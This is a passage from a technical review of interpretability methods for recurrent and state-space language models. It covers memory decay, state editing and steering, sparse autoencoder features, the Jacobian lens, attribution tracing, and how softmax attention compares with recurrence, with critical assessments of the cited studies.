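T_recall = 4.756 (1.365^N − 1) − 0.742

or about 233,000 tokens for the same model. The filler text in this task was repetitive, so a longer text added little information to store.

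Both formulas fit almost perfectly, but the one for the forgetting threshold was fitted to only a few model sizes, up to 370 million parameters. It predicts a threshold of about 95,000 tokens for the 780-million-parameter model, while Chen and colleagues report poor results for that model at training lengths below 128,000 tokens. The linear relationship may therefore not hold much beyond the fitted sizes. The forgetting criterion is also based on prediction errors, so it does not show which heads learned to forget or how their gates changed.

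### Slow channels that the model uses

Slow decay can be useful when the task depends on early text. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) tested Falcon-Mamba-7B and a smaller Mamba model on lists of 8 to 128 short statements such as "Mike likes Sara". The models had to give the last word of one statement. Accuracy was highest for statements at the beginning and end of the list, a pattern also found in human memory, where psychologists call it primacy and recency.

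The recency effect follows from the update, since recent writes have been multiplied by fewer decay factors. Inserting random tokens before the question lowered accuracy, especially for the latest statements. To explain the primacy effect, the researchers looked for channels that barely decay. For each channel, they multiplied the decay factors over the whole list and selected the channel if more than 70 per cent of its state entries kept at least 70 per cent of their initial content. These channels were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17.

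In the three layers with the most selected channels, they then set those channels' decay factors to zero at the first statement. Recall of that statement dropped sharply, while the same intervention on an equal number of random channels had little effect. The model therefore relies on some of its slow channels.

The random channels are a weak control, however, because most of them decay quickly and would have lost the first statement by the time of the question anyway. A stronger comparison would use other channels that decay just as slowly. The intervention also clears everything the channels held before that step, so it cannot show which part of their content carried the answer.

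The gates also responded to wording. When every statement used the same verb, a change in the step size Δ made the model forget more, and recall fell most in the middle of the list. A channel's time constant therefore has to be measured on the text being studied.

### Influence scores

Control theory offers another way to trace memory. A system is controllable if its inputs can steer the state anywhere, and observable if its outputs reveal the state. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, combined the two ideas in an Influence Score for each token i in a Mamba layer:

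I_i = sum over j ≥ i of ||C_j^T (A_j ⋯ A_(i+1)) B_i||

Here B_i writes the token into the state, the transition matrices carry it forward, and C_j reads it at token j.

In three Mamba models, the average score was 6 to 11 times higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third. Tokens in the prompt scored higher than tokens the model generated. In one model, the mean score was 282 for prompts with the crucial information at the end and 254 for prompts with it at the beginning. The researchers interpret this difference as a bias toward recent text.

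The measure itself could produce several of these results. It adds up a token's contributions to later outputs, and an early token has more of them. With a constant gate of 0.99 and equal reads and writes, an early token can score almost 100, while the last token scores 1. The published algorithm also takes absolute values, so contributions never cancel, and it leaves the step size Δ out of the write. A token with Δ = 0.01 therefore gets the same credit for its write as one with Δ = 1, even though it hardly enters the state. The finding of a bias toward recent text is based on averages over differently worded prompts, not on the scores of the crucial tokens.

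Mabrok and Zafari did not test whether deleting high-scoring tokens changes the output more than deleting others. They report in the abstract that only the model trained on the SlimPajama dataset ranked content words above function words, but in the results section they report this for all three models. The score describes possible paths through a layer, and it remains unclear how well it predicts what the network does.

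### Eigenvalue ranges and the MIRA experiments

Luo, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, compared architectures by their poles, the term in signal processing for the eigenvalues that govern a system's response. They froze each layer's coefficients at a single token and derived the possible range. For Mamba, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, they found the real, non-negative eigenvalues already described. The other ranges are:

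| Architecture | Poles |
|---|---|
| RWKV-4 to RWKV-6 | real, between 0 and 1 |
| RetNet | real, from 0.968 to 1 |
| HGRN2 | real, from 0.125 to 1 |
| Hyena, softmax attention | none (a finite weighted sum of past inputs) |
| MIRA | complex, magnitude up to 1 |

These ranges follow from the equations, so they show what each design permits, not which values a released model uses. The comparison leaves out Mamba-3, which also has complex eigenvalues.

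MIRA is a recurrent layer that passes signals through one or more linked stages. With one stage its poles are real, and with two or more they can be complex. Luo and colleagues used this to test whether complex poles help. They trained 65-million-parameter models with one, two, four and eight stages, and the single-stage model had the highest perplexity. But the state grows with the number of stages, and they also found that a larger state generally lowers perplexity, so the improvement could come from complex poles, the larger state or both.

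They also trained models of about 145 million parameters on 512-token texts and tested them on longer texts. The perplexities below are for held-out web text.

| Model | State entries | 512 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 589,824 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| RWKV-7 | 518,400 | 32.6 | 30.7 |
| RWKV-6 | 638,976 | 32.0 | 42.6 |
| Mamba-2 | 2,506,752 | 32.0 | 9.5 × 10^11 |
| Mamba | 313,344 | 35.9 | 5.7 × 10^21 |

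RWKV-7, whose poles are real, also improved on longer texts, so complex poles are not necessary for that improvement. Chen and colleagues' formula would predict Mamba-2's collapse, since it requires training texts of about 8,500 tokens for a state of this size. But the original Mamba also failed, although its state is so small that the formula gives no positive threshold. Either the formula does not apply to that architecture or state size is only part of the cause.

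### Time cells from preset dynamics

Structured dynamics in a trained network may be left over from its initial settings. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, trained agents to pick the longest of three stimuli. Each agent had an S5 memory layer, a state-space model whose coefficients do not depend on the input. The agents reached 88 per cent accuracy. During the pauses between stimuli, 21 per cent of the state units behaved like time cells, neurons that fire at a particular moment in a waiting period, and 62 per cent ramped steadily up or down.

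The same rotation can produce both time-cell and ramping-cell patterns. Suppose a complex state turns by 6 degrees per step and the pause lasts 30 steps. If the state starts at −90 degrees, its real part rises from 0 to 1 at step 15 and then returns to 0, like a time cell. If it starts at 0 degrees, its real part falls from 1 to −1, like a ramping cell. Faster rotations appear as oscillations.

The time cells were present before training because the layer's HiPPO initialisation sets the eigenvalues so that the state compresses its input history efficiently. Training changed these eigenvalues by only about 9 per cent. Agents with random eigenvalues developed no time cells but did comparably well on the original task, so the task did not require them.

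The preset dynamics were useful in other conditions. When Lu and colleagues lengthened the pauses and retrained only the readout, the HiPPO agents partly recovered and the random ones did not. In another experiment, an agent counted laps around a track, and a linear classifier could read the lap number from its state at a fixed time step. These results show why an analyst should compare a trained state with the same layer before training. They do not establish that language models contain time cells, because the agents were small and their inputs were simple.

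### Testing for a slow manifold in a language model

None of these studies followed a task variable along a low-dimensional slow manifold in the state of a language model, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues did for sentiment in much smaller networks. Airlangga and colleagues came closest at this scale, but they found a set of slow channels that preserve early items. Luo and colleagues plotted MIRA's final states for 14,042 exam questions by subject. The plot shows what the state contains after each question, but not how the content moves or whether the model uses it.

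Finding a direction that tracks sentiment would not be enough, because a linear state has such directions almost automatically. Take a head with a scalar gate, choose any matrix M of the same size as the state, multiply the two entry by entry, and let c_t be the sum of the results. Then

c_t = α_t c_(t-1) + k_t^T M v_t

which is the one-number network with a changing gate and input. If the keys and values identify words well enough, an analyst can choose M so that the last term is 1 for "great", −1 for "horrible" and about 0 for neutral words. The number c_t is then a running tally of sentiment, and a gate near one makes it last. The analyst could construct a tally of words that begin with "b" in the same way. Neither tally shows that the model reads that number.

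A single Mamba-2 head cannot have a slow manifold, because all directions of its state decay equally fast. Heads with different gates can separate fast and slow directions, but the slow part is then the entire state of the slow heads, usually 8,192 entries per head. Any low-dimensional variable would have to come from what the model writes to those heads and reads from them. Gated DeltaNet can separate fast and slow directions within a head, but the fast direction changes with the key at every token.

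A convincing test would start with a purely recurrent model, since a hybrid's softmax layers could recover the sentiment from their cache. It would need several measurements:

- **A variable that word position does not reveal.** Pairs of reviews could differ only in a few early sentiment words and be identical afterwards. The analyst would fit the direction on some pairs and test it on others, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a small dataset by chance.
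- **Motion under real text.** The analyst would shift the state along the candidate direction by as much as one sentiment word does, let both copies read the same continuation, and measure how quickly the difference decays. A shift of equal size off the proposed manifold should decay much faster. All later layers must be free to respond to the shift.
- **An effect on the answer.** The shift should change the predicted sentiment by about as much as the word itself, and a shift in the opposite direction should reverse the effect. Equally large shifts in other directions of the same slow heads are the essential control, because they persist just as long.
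- **A comparison with the untrained model.** Slow decay may come from the initial settings, whereas a match between the direction that sentiment words write and the direction the output reads should appear only with training.

The gates also determine how long the effect should last. If they average 0.999 in the heads concerned, the time constant is about 1,000 tokens. If the effect on the answer lasts much longer than expected from the gates, the model must have copied the information to another head or layer.

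## Reading and editing the recurrent state

To test whether a language model uses part of its state, an analyst has to change that part and predict the effects. In a linear recurrent layer, the first part of this prediction, how the change affects the layer's later states, is exact for fixed layer inputs.

### How an edit travels through its layer

Suppose an analyst adds a matrix E to a head's state just after token s, while an unedited copy of the model reads the same continuation. As with two different starting states, the later writes cancel, and at token t the difference between the two copies is

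A_t A_(t-1) ⋯ A_(s+1) E

The formula holds for edits of any size, including replacing the whole state with one from another text, in which case E is the difference between the two states. It requires the later gates and keys to be the same in both copies. They always are when both copies process the same text, because each layer influences only the layers above it.

An edit often has the same form as a write, E = ε a b^T, with a key direction a, a value direction b and a size ε. The transition matrices multiply E from the left, so they act only on a. With P for their product, the head's readout changes by

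ε (q_t · P a) b

The readout therefore always moves along b, and the later text determines only how far and with which sign. (The original Mamba is an exception, because each column of its state has its own decay factors.)

For example, let a = (1, 0), and let one more token pass through a Gated DeltaNet head with key (0.6, 0.8), gate 0.99 and β = 0.5. Then P a = (0.81, −0.24). A query along (1, 0) now returns 81 per cent of the edit, and a query along (0, 1), which returned none of it before, returns −24 per cent.

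### From an edited write to a changed prediction

Young extends this to the model's predictions, with a formula for the change in a token's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities). The published equations switch between two orientations of the state. With keys on the left, as here, the formula is

change in logit ≈ ε G (a · q_t) (b · W^T u)

where u is the token's output embedding and W is the projection that carries the head's readout into the residual stream. The published version leaves W implicit. G is the product of the gates since the edit, multiplied by a correction for the later layers. The formula makes three approximations:

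- Later keys do not overlap with a, so P a is just a multiplied by the gates. In the example, this would give (0.99, 0) instead of (0.81, −0.24).
- The edit is small. The readout passes through a normalisation, an output gate and all the later layers, and the formula replaces these with their derivative.
- The later layers rescale the change without turning it, so a single number can account for them.

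In one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the formula explained a median of 98 per cent of the variance in the measured logit changes. The main text describes this as a prediction without fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, Young fitted a scale factor for each combination of prompt, feature and token, which leaves the formula much less to predict. In a separate test of 2,000 single edits, pooled across prompts, the formula gave the right sign 84.6 per cent of the time but explained none of the variance in size. The fit was also close only for the most probable tokens. For the token ranked 50th, the formula explained about 5 per cent of the variance.

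### Replacing a write with a learned feature

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to represent activations as sums of a few learned features. These features are normally vectors, which cannot replace a matrix-shaped write. In Young's WriteSAE, each feature is an outer product, like the write of a Gated DeltaNet layer. Young trained dictionaries of 2,048 such features on states that Qwen3.5-0.8B produced while processing 5,000 web texts. In the head Young studied most, 316 of the features remained in use.

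In the main test, Young replaced the model's own write at a single token with the feature that had the largest coefficient there, then ran the rest of the model. For comparison, Young also deleted the write or replaced it with a random outer product with the same coefficient. The table gives the median KL divergence from the unedited model's predictions. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

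| Layer | Positions | Feature inserted | Write deleted | Random write | Feature closer than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The feature did better than deletion at 92.4 per cent of the 4,851 positions, but deletion is a weak baseline. In a follow-up on layer 9, the model's most probable next token still changed at about 40 per cent of positions with the feature in place, compared with 63 to 70 per cent after deletion. In another test, Young deleted every write at which a feature resembling the model's own writes was active, and the prediction error on 20 passages rose by only 0.005 bits per token. Given this result, it is hard to see how deleting a single write could change the predictions as much as the table indicates.

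Matching the matrix shape may matter less than WriteSAE's design implies. Young also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the flattened states and kept only the strongest outer product of each reconstruction. This did better than deletion at 91.4 per cent of positions in layer 9, against 91.3 per cent for WriteSAE. The matched shape helped more in Mamba-2, where WriteSAE scored 82.9 per cent and the ordinary autoencoder 76.3 per cent. In a larger test on the same 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, WriteSAE scored 88.1 per cent.

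In three other models, the replacement did no better than chance:

| Model | Feature closer than deletion |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48% of 600 positions |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 48.3% of 395 positions |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.3% of 6,591 positions |

The dictionary for Qwen3.5-4B reconstructed its states more accurately than the one for the smaller model, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee usable features. In DeltaNet, the few features that resembled writes matched them almost perfectly. Young's explanation is that DeltaNet has no gate, so its state accumulates the whole history, and the features match the average write instead of the write at a given token.

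The features also depend on the random seed used in training. When Young repeated the training with other seeds, the number of features of each type varied by only 4 to 12 per cent, but fewer than 1 per cent of individual features recurred. Outer-product features often approximate a write in this model, but their low recurrence is a reason not to treat any one of them as a unit that the model itself uses.

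### Steering text with extra writes

The logit formula also gives the value direction to write to promote a chosen token, W^T u. Young wrote this direction at three consecutive positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, at three times the size of the model's own write, and let the model generate 20 tokens. For target tokens that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the target rose from 33.3 to 100 per cent in 300 trials. Doubling the size of the edit worked less well, apparently because the edit outweighed the context. Targets initially ranked below about 17,000th never appeared.

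The 300 trials reused 30 prompts and compared the edited model with the unedited model, not with one given random writes of the same size. Young believes this is the first steering of a recurrent layer's memory, but Paulo, Marshall and Belrose had steered language models through their recurrent states in 2024. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2 across 3,600 trials.

In another experiment with a better control, amplifying the features in Qwen3.5-4B that were most active at sentence boundaries reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while amplifying random features raised them to 19.0. The same approach failed for proper nouns in another layer because no feature there clearly distinguished them from other words.

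Erasing a feature had a statistically clear effect, but it was too small to matter in practice. At 150 positions where one feature was active, removing its write lowered the probability of the token it promoted most by about 11 per cent. That token typically ranked around 68,000th before the edit and 77,000th after it.

### The Jacobian lens on Mamba states

A dictionary describes the content of a state, while the Jacobian lens identifies the words that the state makes the model more likely to produce. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the lens in 2026 for the residual stream of transformers. Wang and Reid extended it to the recurrent states of Mamba models in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026).

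The lens comes from derivatives, so nobody has to train it on labelled concepts. Let Z be one entry of the final layer's residual stream, summed over the current and later tokens. Let d_t be the derivative of Z with respect to a head's readout o_t, which accounts for all the later layers. The derivative of Z with respect to the state S_t is then

H_t = q_t d_t^T + A_(t+1)^T H_(t+1)

The first term is the state's effect through the current readout, and the second is its effect through later states. The calculation runs backward from the last token and uses the same transition matrices that carry an edit forward.

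Wang and Reid computed these derivatives for every entry of the final residual stream and averaged them over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each. This gives each layer a fixed linear map that converts a state into a vector like those in the final residual stream. The model's own output step then uses that vector to rank every word in the vocabulary.

They applied the lens to Mamba-1 (2.8 billion parameters), Mamba-2 (2.7 billion), and two versions of Mamba-3 (1.5 billion). The test prompts required an intermediate concept that was not the answer and not necessarily the next word. The scores below are for Mamba-2. A score of 1 means the concept always ranked first in at least one layer, and 0 means it never reached the top 100.

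| Task | Residual stream | State | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Translation | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

Shuffling the state's entries before applying the lens reduced its scores to between 0.02 and 0.16, so having more entries does not explain the state's advantage over the residual stream. In the other three Mamba models, the state scored higher than the residual stream on four or five of the six tasks.

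One prompt was a question about what the US state containing the Space Needle borders to the north. In layer 28 of Mamba-2, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" fell out of the top 100 in every layer during "its northern border" and returned only at the end. This is consistent with the state carrying the concept from token to token, but the pattern did not hold for every prompt. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never reached the top 100 in the state.

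Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words. Near the end of the list, between 5.9 and 7.5 earlier words appeared among the state lens's top five predictions in at least one layer, depending on the model. For Pythia, a transformer of similar size, the number was 2.1 when the lens was applied to the residual stream. These numbers cover only what can be decoded with the lens, and the state may hold much more. Pythia also stores earlier words in its key-value cache, to which the lens was not applied.

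The method averages derivatives across passages, which is a weakness because the effect of a change depends on the text. Wang and Reid compared derivatives from 200 passages in Mamba-2's residual stream and found an average cosine similarity of 0.03 in the first layer and 0.54 in layer 56. A fixed map is therefore a rough summary in early layers.

### Naming a concept and using it

The lens also provides a direction in the state for each word. To replace one concept with another, let e_1 be the direction of the source and e_2 that of the target, both of length one. The established method exchanges the state's coordinates along the two directions. If the state already leans toward the target, this exchange pushes it the wrong way. Wang and Reid's method adds

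|x · e_1| (e_2 − e_1)

to the flattened state x, which always moves it toward the target.

They tried both methods on two kinds of task. In the first, the prompt asked for a member of a category, such as a country, and the edit succeeded if the target entered the five most probable next tokens. In the second, the model had to use the new concept. For example, if the edit replaced Einstein with Newton in a question about a physicist's first name, the correct output was "Isaac". The table gives the results of editing only the recurrent state. Nemotron-3.5 is a hybrid model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token.

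| Model | Naming, exchange | Naming, new method | Using the concept, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 31 of 446 | 290 of 446 | 1 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 1 of 335 | 258 of 335 | 2 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 7 of 728 | 662 of 728 | 16 of 90 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 0 of 621 | 489 of 621 | 5 of 90 |

For each of the three Mamba models, one success in the last column was an answer the model already gave without the edit. Excluding these leaves 15 new successes in Mamba-3, one in Mamba-2 and none in Mamba-1. An earlier signed edit, built only from the lens's current-readout term, succeeded in 19 of 90 cases in Mamba-3, compared with 1 of 90 for random directions.

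Editing the residual stream along with the recurrent state made Mamba-3 perform worse. None of the 90 trials gave the requested answer, and in 74 of them the model output the replacement concept. For example, one edit replaced "elephant" with "snake", and the requested answer was "tongue". The model produced "tongue" with the state edit alone, but "snake" with both edits. A strong push toward a word can evidently make the model output that word instead of the answer that depends on it.

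These interventions are large. They change the state at every token of the prompt and in many layers, and the edits can accumulate because the state carries each one forward. When Wang and Reid limited each edit in Mamba-2 to about 0.03 per cent of the state's size, the target rose in rank in 332 of the 335 naming trials, but only 49 trials succeeded. The directions therefore have the intended effect, but the high success rates depend on the size of the edits.

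### A stored direction changes with age

A fixed probe looks for a feature along the same direction at every token. In most recurrent layers, however, the transition matrices turn the key direction of a stored item as the text goes on. How it turns depends on the layer:

- In Mamba-2, one gate multiplies the whole state, so an item shrinks without turning.
- In Kimi Delta Attention, the channels decay at different rates. With gates of 0.99 and 0.9 and no overlapping keys, an item stored along (0.6, 0.8) is at (0.49, 0.10) after 20 tokens, so it has turned by about 42 degrees.
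- In DeltaNet, each new key removes part of an older item that overlaps with it, which turns what remains away from the new key.
- In Mamba-3, the state rotates. At 0.1 radians per token, an item is almost perpendicular to its original direction after 16 tokens and points the opposite way after 31.

A probe trained on newly stored items can therefore miss an old one, or output its opposite, even though the information is still in the state. It can also mistake one feature for another. In the Mamba-3 example, an item written along the first axis lies almost exactly along the second after 16 tokens, so the probe would classify it as a new item of a different kind.

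*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then overlap, so a readout along one of them also picks up others. In temporal superposition, the overlap between two stored features also depends on when the layer wrote each of them.

Because the state update is linear, a probe for new items can be corrected to read older ones. If p is the original probe and P is the product of the transition matrices since the old item was written, the corrected probe is (P^(−1))^T p. For Mamba-3, this means rotating the probe along with the state and scaling it up to offset the decay. The correction fails if P has no inverse, as after a delta-rule update with β = 1, which completely erases the content along the current key. It also requires the analyst to know or guess when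 the item was written.

The Jacobian lens avoids part of this problem because it derives its directions from how the model reads the present state, not from how an item was represented when it was new. For Mamba-3, Wang and Reid converted every state and derivative to the current token's rotated coordinates before averaging, because contributions from different positions could otherwise have cancelled out.

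### Scaling channels in Mamba

A cruder edit multiplies whole channels by a constant, regardless of their content. Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for places in Mamba-130M where information passes through too few components. They split each layer's weights into sparsely used parts and found that the spread of activity over those parts peaked in layer 20. They traced much of this peak to the bias that helps set the step size Δ.

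They looked for activations in that layer that varied strongly with the input, zeroed each in turn, and measured how much next-token accuracy fell. They then multiplied the 435 most important activations by 5 and another 155 by 2. They chose these factors once for each model, on general text. They report an average improvement of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks.

The evidence for a narrow bottleneck is weak, because the paper's criterion selected 668 of 768 candidates, or 87 per cent, and the intervention amplified 590 of them. The reported gains are also inconsistent. For Mamba, the average improvement of 23.32 per cent exceeds the largest improvement, which is 17.5 per cent on the instruction-following test IFEval. The paper's own comparison of layers gives the steered model 72.5 per cent on IFEval, the same score as the unsteered model.

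They also retrained Mamba from scratch with a modified design, and its average on the long-context test RULER rose from 72.6 to 81.7 per cent. The new design included seven changes, so the result does not show whether removing the bottleneck caused the improvement. The RULER texts were only 1,000 tokens long.

### Tracing an answer back through the memory

An analyst may also want to know which words in a prompt produced a given answer. In a recurrent layer, a word's influence passes through every state between the word and the answer. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence in models with Gated DeltaNet layers.

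The method runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with the words being scored replaced by an end-of-text token. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those words. A word's share is positive if the word made the response more likely and negative if it made the response less likely.

Masking can change the gate and the state at the same time, so the resulting change can be divided between them in more than one way. Suppose the gate is 0.5 in the masked run and 0.9 in the original, while an entry of the state is 2 in the masked run and 10 in the original. The retained content, which is their product, is then 1 in the masked run and 9 in the original, a difference of 8. Using derivatives taken at the original run would assign 7.2 to the state and 4 to the gate, which adds up to 11.2. Changing the gate first assigns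 0.8 to the gate and 7.2 to the state, and changing the state first assigns 4 to each. DeltaTrace averages the two orders, giving 2.4 to the gate and 5.6 to the state, which add up to 8.

Similar rules for all the other operations make the words' shares sum exactly to the measured difference, but the size of each share still depends on the choice of replacement token and on the decision to average.

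Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with an earlier method, FlashTrace, on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model, using 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. On questions that require combining several facts, DeltaTrace ranked all the supporting facts highly enough in 46 of 48 cases, compared with 28 for FlashTrace. It also found more of the annotated evidence on all ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks. On 9 of the 13 tasks, masking the words DeltaTrace ranked highest first lowered the response's score faster than following FlashTrace's ranking. The masked words were replaced with the end-of-text token, which DeltaTrace also uses as its reference, so this test may favour DeltaTrace.

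These tests are still stronger evidence than Mabrok and Zafari gave for their influence scores. But DeltaTrace's scores cover the whole network, so in a hybrid model they do not separate a word's influence on the answer through the recurrent state from its influence through the softmax layers.

### Effects in later layers

The exact formula for an edit applies only to the edited layer, because the layers above respond nonlinearly to its changed readout. The earlier two-layer network, with h_t = 0.5 h_(t-1) + 1 and g_t = h_t/(1 + h_t) × g_(t-1) + h_t, rests at h = 2 and g = 6. If an edit adds 2 to h, one step later h is 1 above its resting value and g is 1.5 above. If the edit subtracts 2 instead, h is 1 below and g is 2 below, so opposite edits have exactly opposite effects only in the lower layer.

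Young's results suggest that predictions fail at this second stage. In Mamba-2, one gate multiplies the whole state, so the formula describes the edited layer exactly, without the assumption about later keys. Yet the formula explained none of the variance in Mamba-2's logit changes. Young attributes this to the lack of a comparable gate, but the algebra suggests that the cause is the remaining approximations, which concern the path from the readout to the logits. The formula also failed in Qwen3.5-4B, although it fitted well in the smaller model, which has the same kind of recurrent layer.

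An analyst can separate an edit's direct and indirect effects on the prediction at a later token by running the model twice. In the first run, all the later layers start that token with the states (and, in a hybrid, the caches) from the unedited model, so the edit can change the prediction only through the edited layer's readout at that token. In the second run, the later layers keep whatever they have stored since the edit. The difference between the two predictions is the indirect effect, which depends on copies or consequences of the edit stored in later layers.

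When the model generates its own text, the exact formula stops applying even to the edited layer once the edit changes a chosen token, because the different token changes that layer's gates, keys and writes.

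## What the equivalence implies for softmax attention

The analysis of recurrent states would cover most language models if it carried over to softmax attention. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos and colleagues wrote that their recurrent form could in theory represent softmax transformers too. The obstacle, which they also noted, is that the feature map that reproduces the exponential has infinitely many entries.

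### The exponential needs infinitely many features

With the scaling factor 1/√d absorbed into the query, softmax attention compares a query and a key through

exp(q · k) = 1 + q · k + (q · k)²/2! + (q · k)³/3! + …

Each power splits into a query part and a key part. For vectors of two numbers,

(q · k)² = q_1² k_1² + 2 q_1 q_2 k_1 k_2 + q_2² k_2²

which is the dot product of (q_1², √2 q_1 q_2, q_2²) with the same function of k. Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, use this to write the softmax numerator as a sum of infinitely many recurrent networks. The nth network adds up outer products of the values with all the products of n key entries, and the readout weights it by 1/n!. The network with n = 1 is linear attention without a feature map.

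The 4,096 second-order features of a 64-number key include duplicates, since k_1 k_2 and k_2 k_1 are the same. Huang (2026), in *Expanding Attention*, gives the number of distinct products of order m as the binomial coefficient (d + m − 1 choose m). For keys and values of 64 numbers each, the states have these sizes:

| Order | Distinct features | Entries in the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 4,096 |
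| 2 | 2,080 | 133,120 |
| 3 | 45,760 | 2,928,640 |
| 10 | about 621 billion | about 40 trillion |

No choice of feature map φ can make the state finite. If φ has D entries, then for any D + 1 different keys, each also used as a query, the matrix of similarities φ(k_i) · φ(k_j) has rank at most D. But the matrix of exp(k_i · k_j) has full rank for any set of different keys, so the two matrices cannot be equal. For example, the one-number keys 0 and 1 give the exponential matrix [ 1, 1 ; 1, e ], whose determinant is e − 1, which is not zero, so a single feature is not enough even for two keys.

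Truncating the series is accurate only when the dot products are small. The terms up to second order give 2.5 for exp(1), close to the true value of 2.72, but 18.5 for exp(5), which is 148. For exp(−5), which is 0.007, they give 8.5, so a token that softmax attention would give almost no weight gets almost half the weight of one with a dot product of 5. Huang normalises queries and keys first and reports an error of 0.00065 at second order. Normalisation is needed because large dot products require more terms. Huang attributes the need to the series' radius of convergence, but the exponential series converges everywhere.

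The higher orders also matter for quality. Mongaras and Larson trained language models with about 300 million parameters and found that powers up to the tenth were enough to match the training loss of softmax attention almost exactly. (A program can raise the dot products to these powers directly, without storing the enormous states.) Adding higher powers to linear attention with ReLU or elu feature maps improved the models, but they still performed worse than softmax. Replacing the softmax denominator with an ordinary vector norm did not make the models worse. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) also treats linear attention as a first-order approximation whose accuracy improves with larger, higher-order states.

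Even the infinite state would be of little use for fixed-point analysis. Every order has the same additive update as plain linear attention, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues are all one whatever the weights, and a trained transformer would have the same Jacobian as an untrained one.

### The growing cache as the state

The infinite state after t tokens is a sum of t outer products, so t keys and t values determine it. The key-value cache, which stores them, is therefore a finite description of the same state and grows with the text. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* proves that this description is exact, because attention is causal and a new token cannot change the vectors at earlier positions.

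Since the cache grows at every token, the matrix of derivatives of its update is not square and has no eigenvalues. In a single layer without position encodings, the output still settles when one token repeats, at the same slow 1/t rate as in normalised linear attention. Settling can take much longer than in linear attention, because the exponential gives an earlier token whose score exceeds the repeated token's by s as much weight as e^s repetitions. That is about 148 repetitions when s is 5 and about 22,000 when s is 10.

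A model that sees only the last T tokens has a state space of fixed size. If it always chooses the most probable token, its text must eventually repeat in a cycle, as with a recurrent state of finite precision. The bound on the cycle's length is too weak to explain the loops that people notice, although the same paper presents this result as the reason language models loop. GPT-2-small, with 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, has about 10^4,814 possible windows, and the theorem allows a cycle that long.

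The fixed points of this system are also uninformative. A window is a fixed point only if dropping its first token and appending the next one leaves it unchanged, so only windows that repeat a single token can be fixed points. Because windows are discrete, they also have no nearby states from which to compute a Jacobian.

A sliding cache, which drops its oldest keys and values, holds continuous numbers, so it has a Jacobian. Without position encodings, a repeated token fills the cache with identical copies from any starting state, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues are all zero. In the infinite-feature form they are all one, so in both cases the eigenvalues are independent of what the transformer has learned.

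### Mamba written as attention

In the opposite direction the translation is exact and finite. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write out Mamba's recurrence as a sum over earlier tokens, as earlier sections did for Mamba-2. In one channel, token j contributes to the output at token i with the weight

w_(i,j) = C_i^T (A_i A_(i-1) ⋯ A_(j+1)) B_j

where B_j includes the step size. These weights form an implicit attention matrix for each channel. A small vision version of Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads.

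These matrices let researchers apply methods developed for transformers. One is attention rollout, which estimates how much each input token influences the final answer. It averages the matrices in each layer, adds the identity to account for the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers. Ali and colleagues also adapted a method that combines the matrices with gradients for a particular answer. On models of similar size, the resulting explanations scored about as well as those for transformers.

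Unlike softmax weights, Mamba's can be negative and have no fixed sum, which changes what these methods measure:

- A weight of 0.3 is not 30 per cent of anything. Its importance depends on the other weights in the row and on the size of the input it multiplies.
- Contributions can cancel. If two tokens carry the same input with weights 0.5 and −0.5, together they contribute nothing. Ali and colleagues plotted absolute values, so both tokens would look important. This also weakens the visual similarity they found between the maps of Mamba and Pythia.
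- Averaging can hide an influence. A token with weight 1 in one channel and −1 in another has an average weight of zero, although it affects both channels.

Negative weights also let a layer compute differences between tokens. Softmax attention can only average their values, and repeated averaging makes token vectors more alike. In the 2024 version of the paper, Ali and colleagues report that this smoothing is weaker in Mamba's implicit attention than in softmax attention.

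Every linear recurrent layer can be written as an attention matrix, but an attention matrix can be written as a recurrent layer with a fixed-size state only if the blocks of weights linking earlier tokens to later ones all have limited rank. For example, suppose 1,000 earlier tokens affect 1,000 later ones. In a recurrent head with 128 key dimensions, all this influence passes through the state between the two groups, so the block linking them has rank at most 128. In softmax attention, its rank can be 1,000. Trained transformers may sometimes come close to meeting the limited-rank condition, as the small caches of Oren and colleagues suggest, but softmax attention does not guarantee it.

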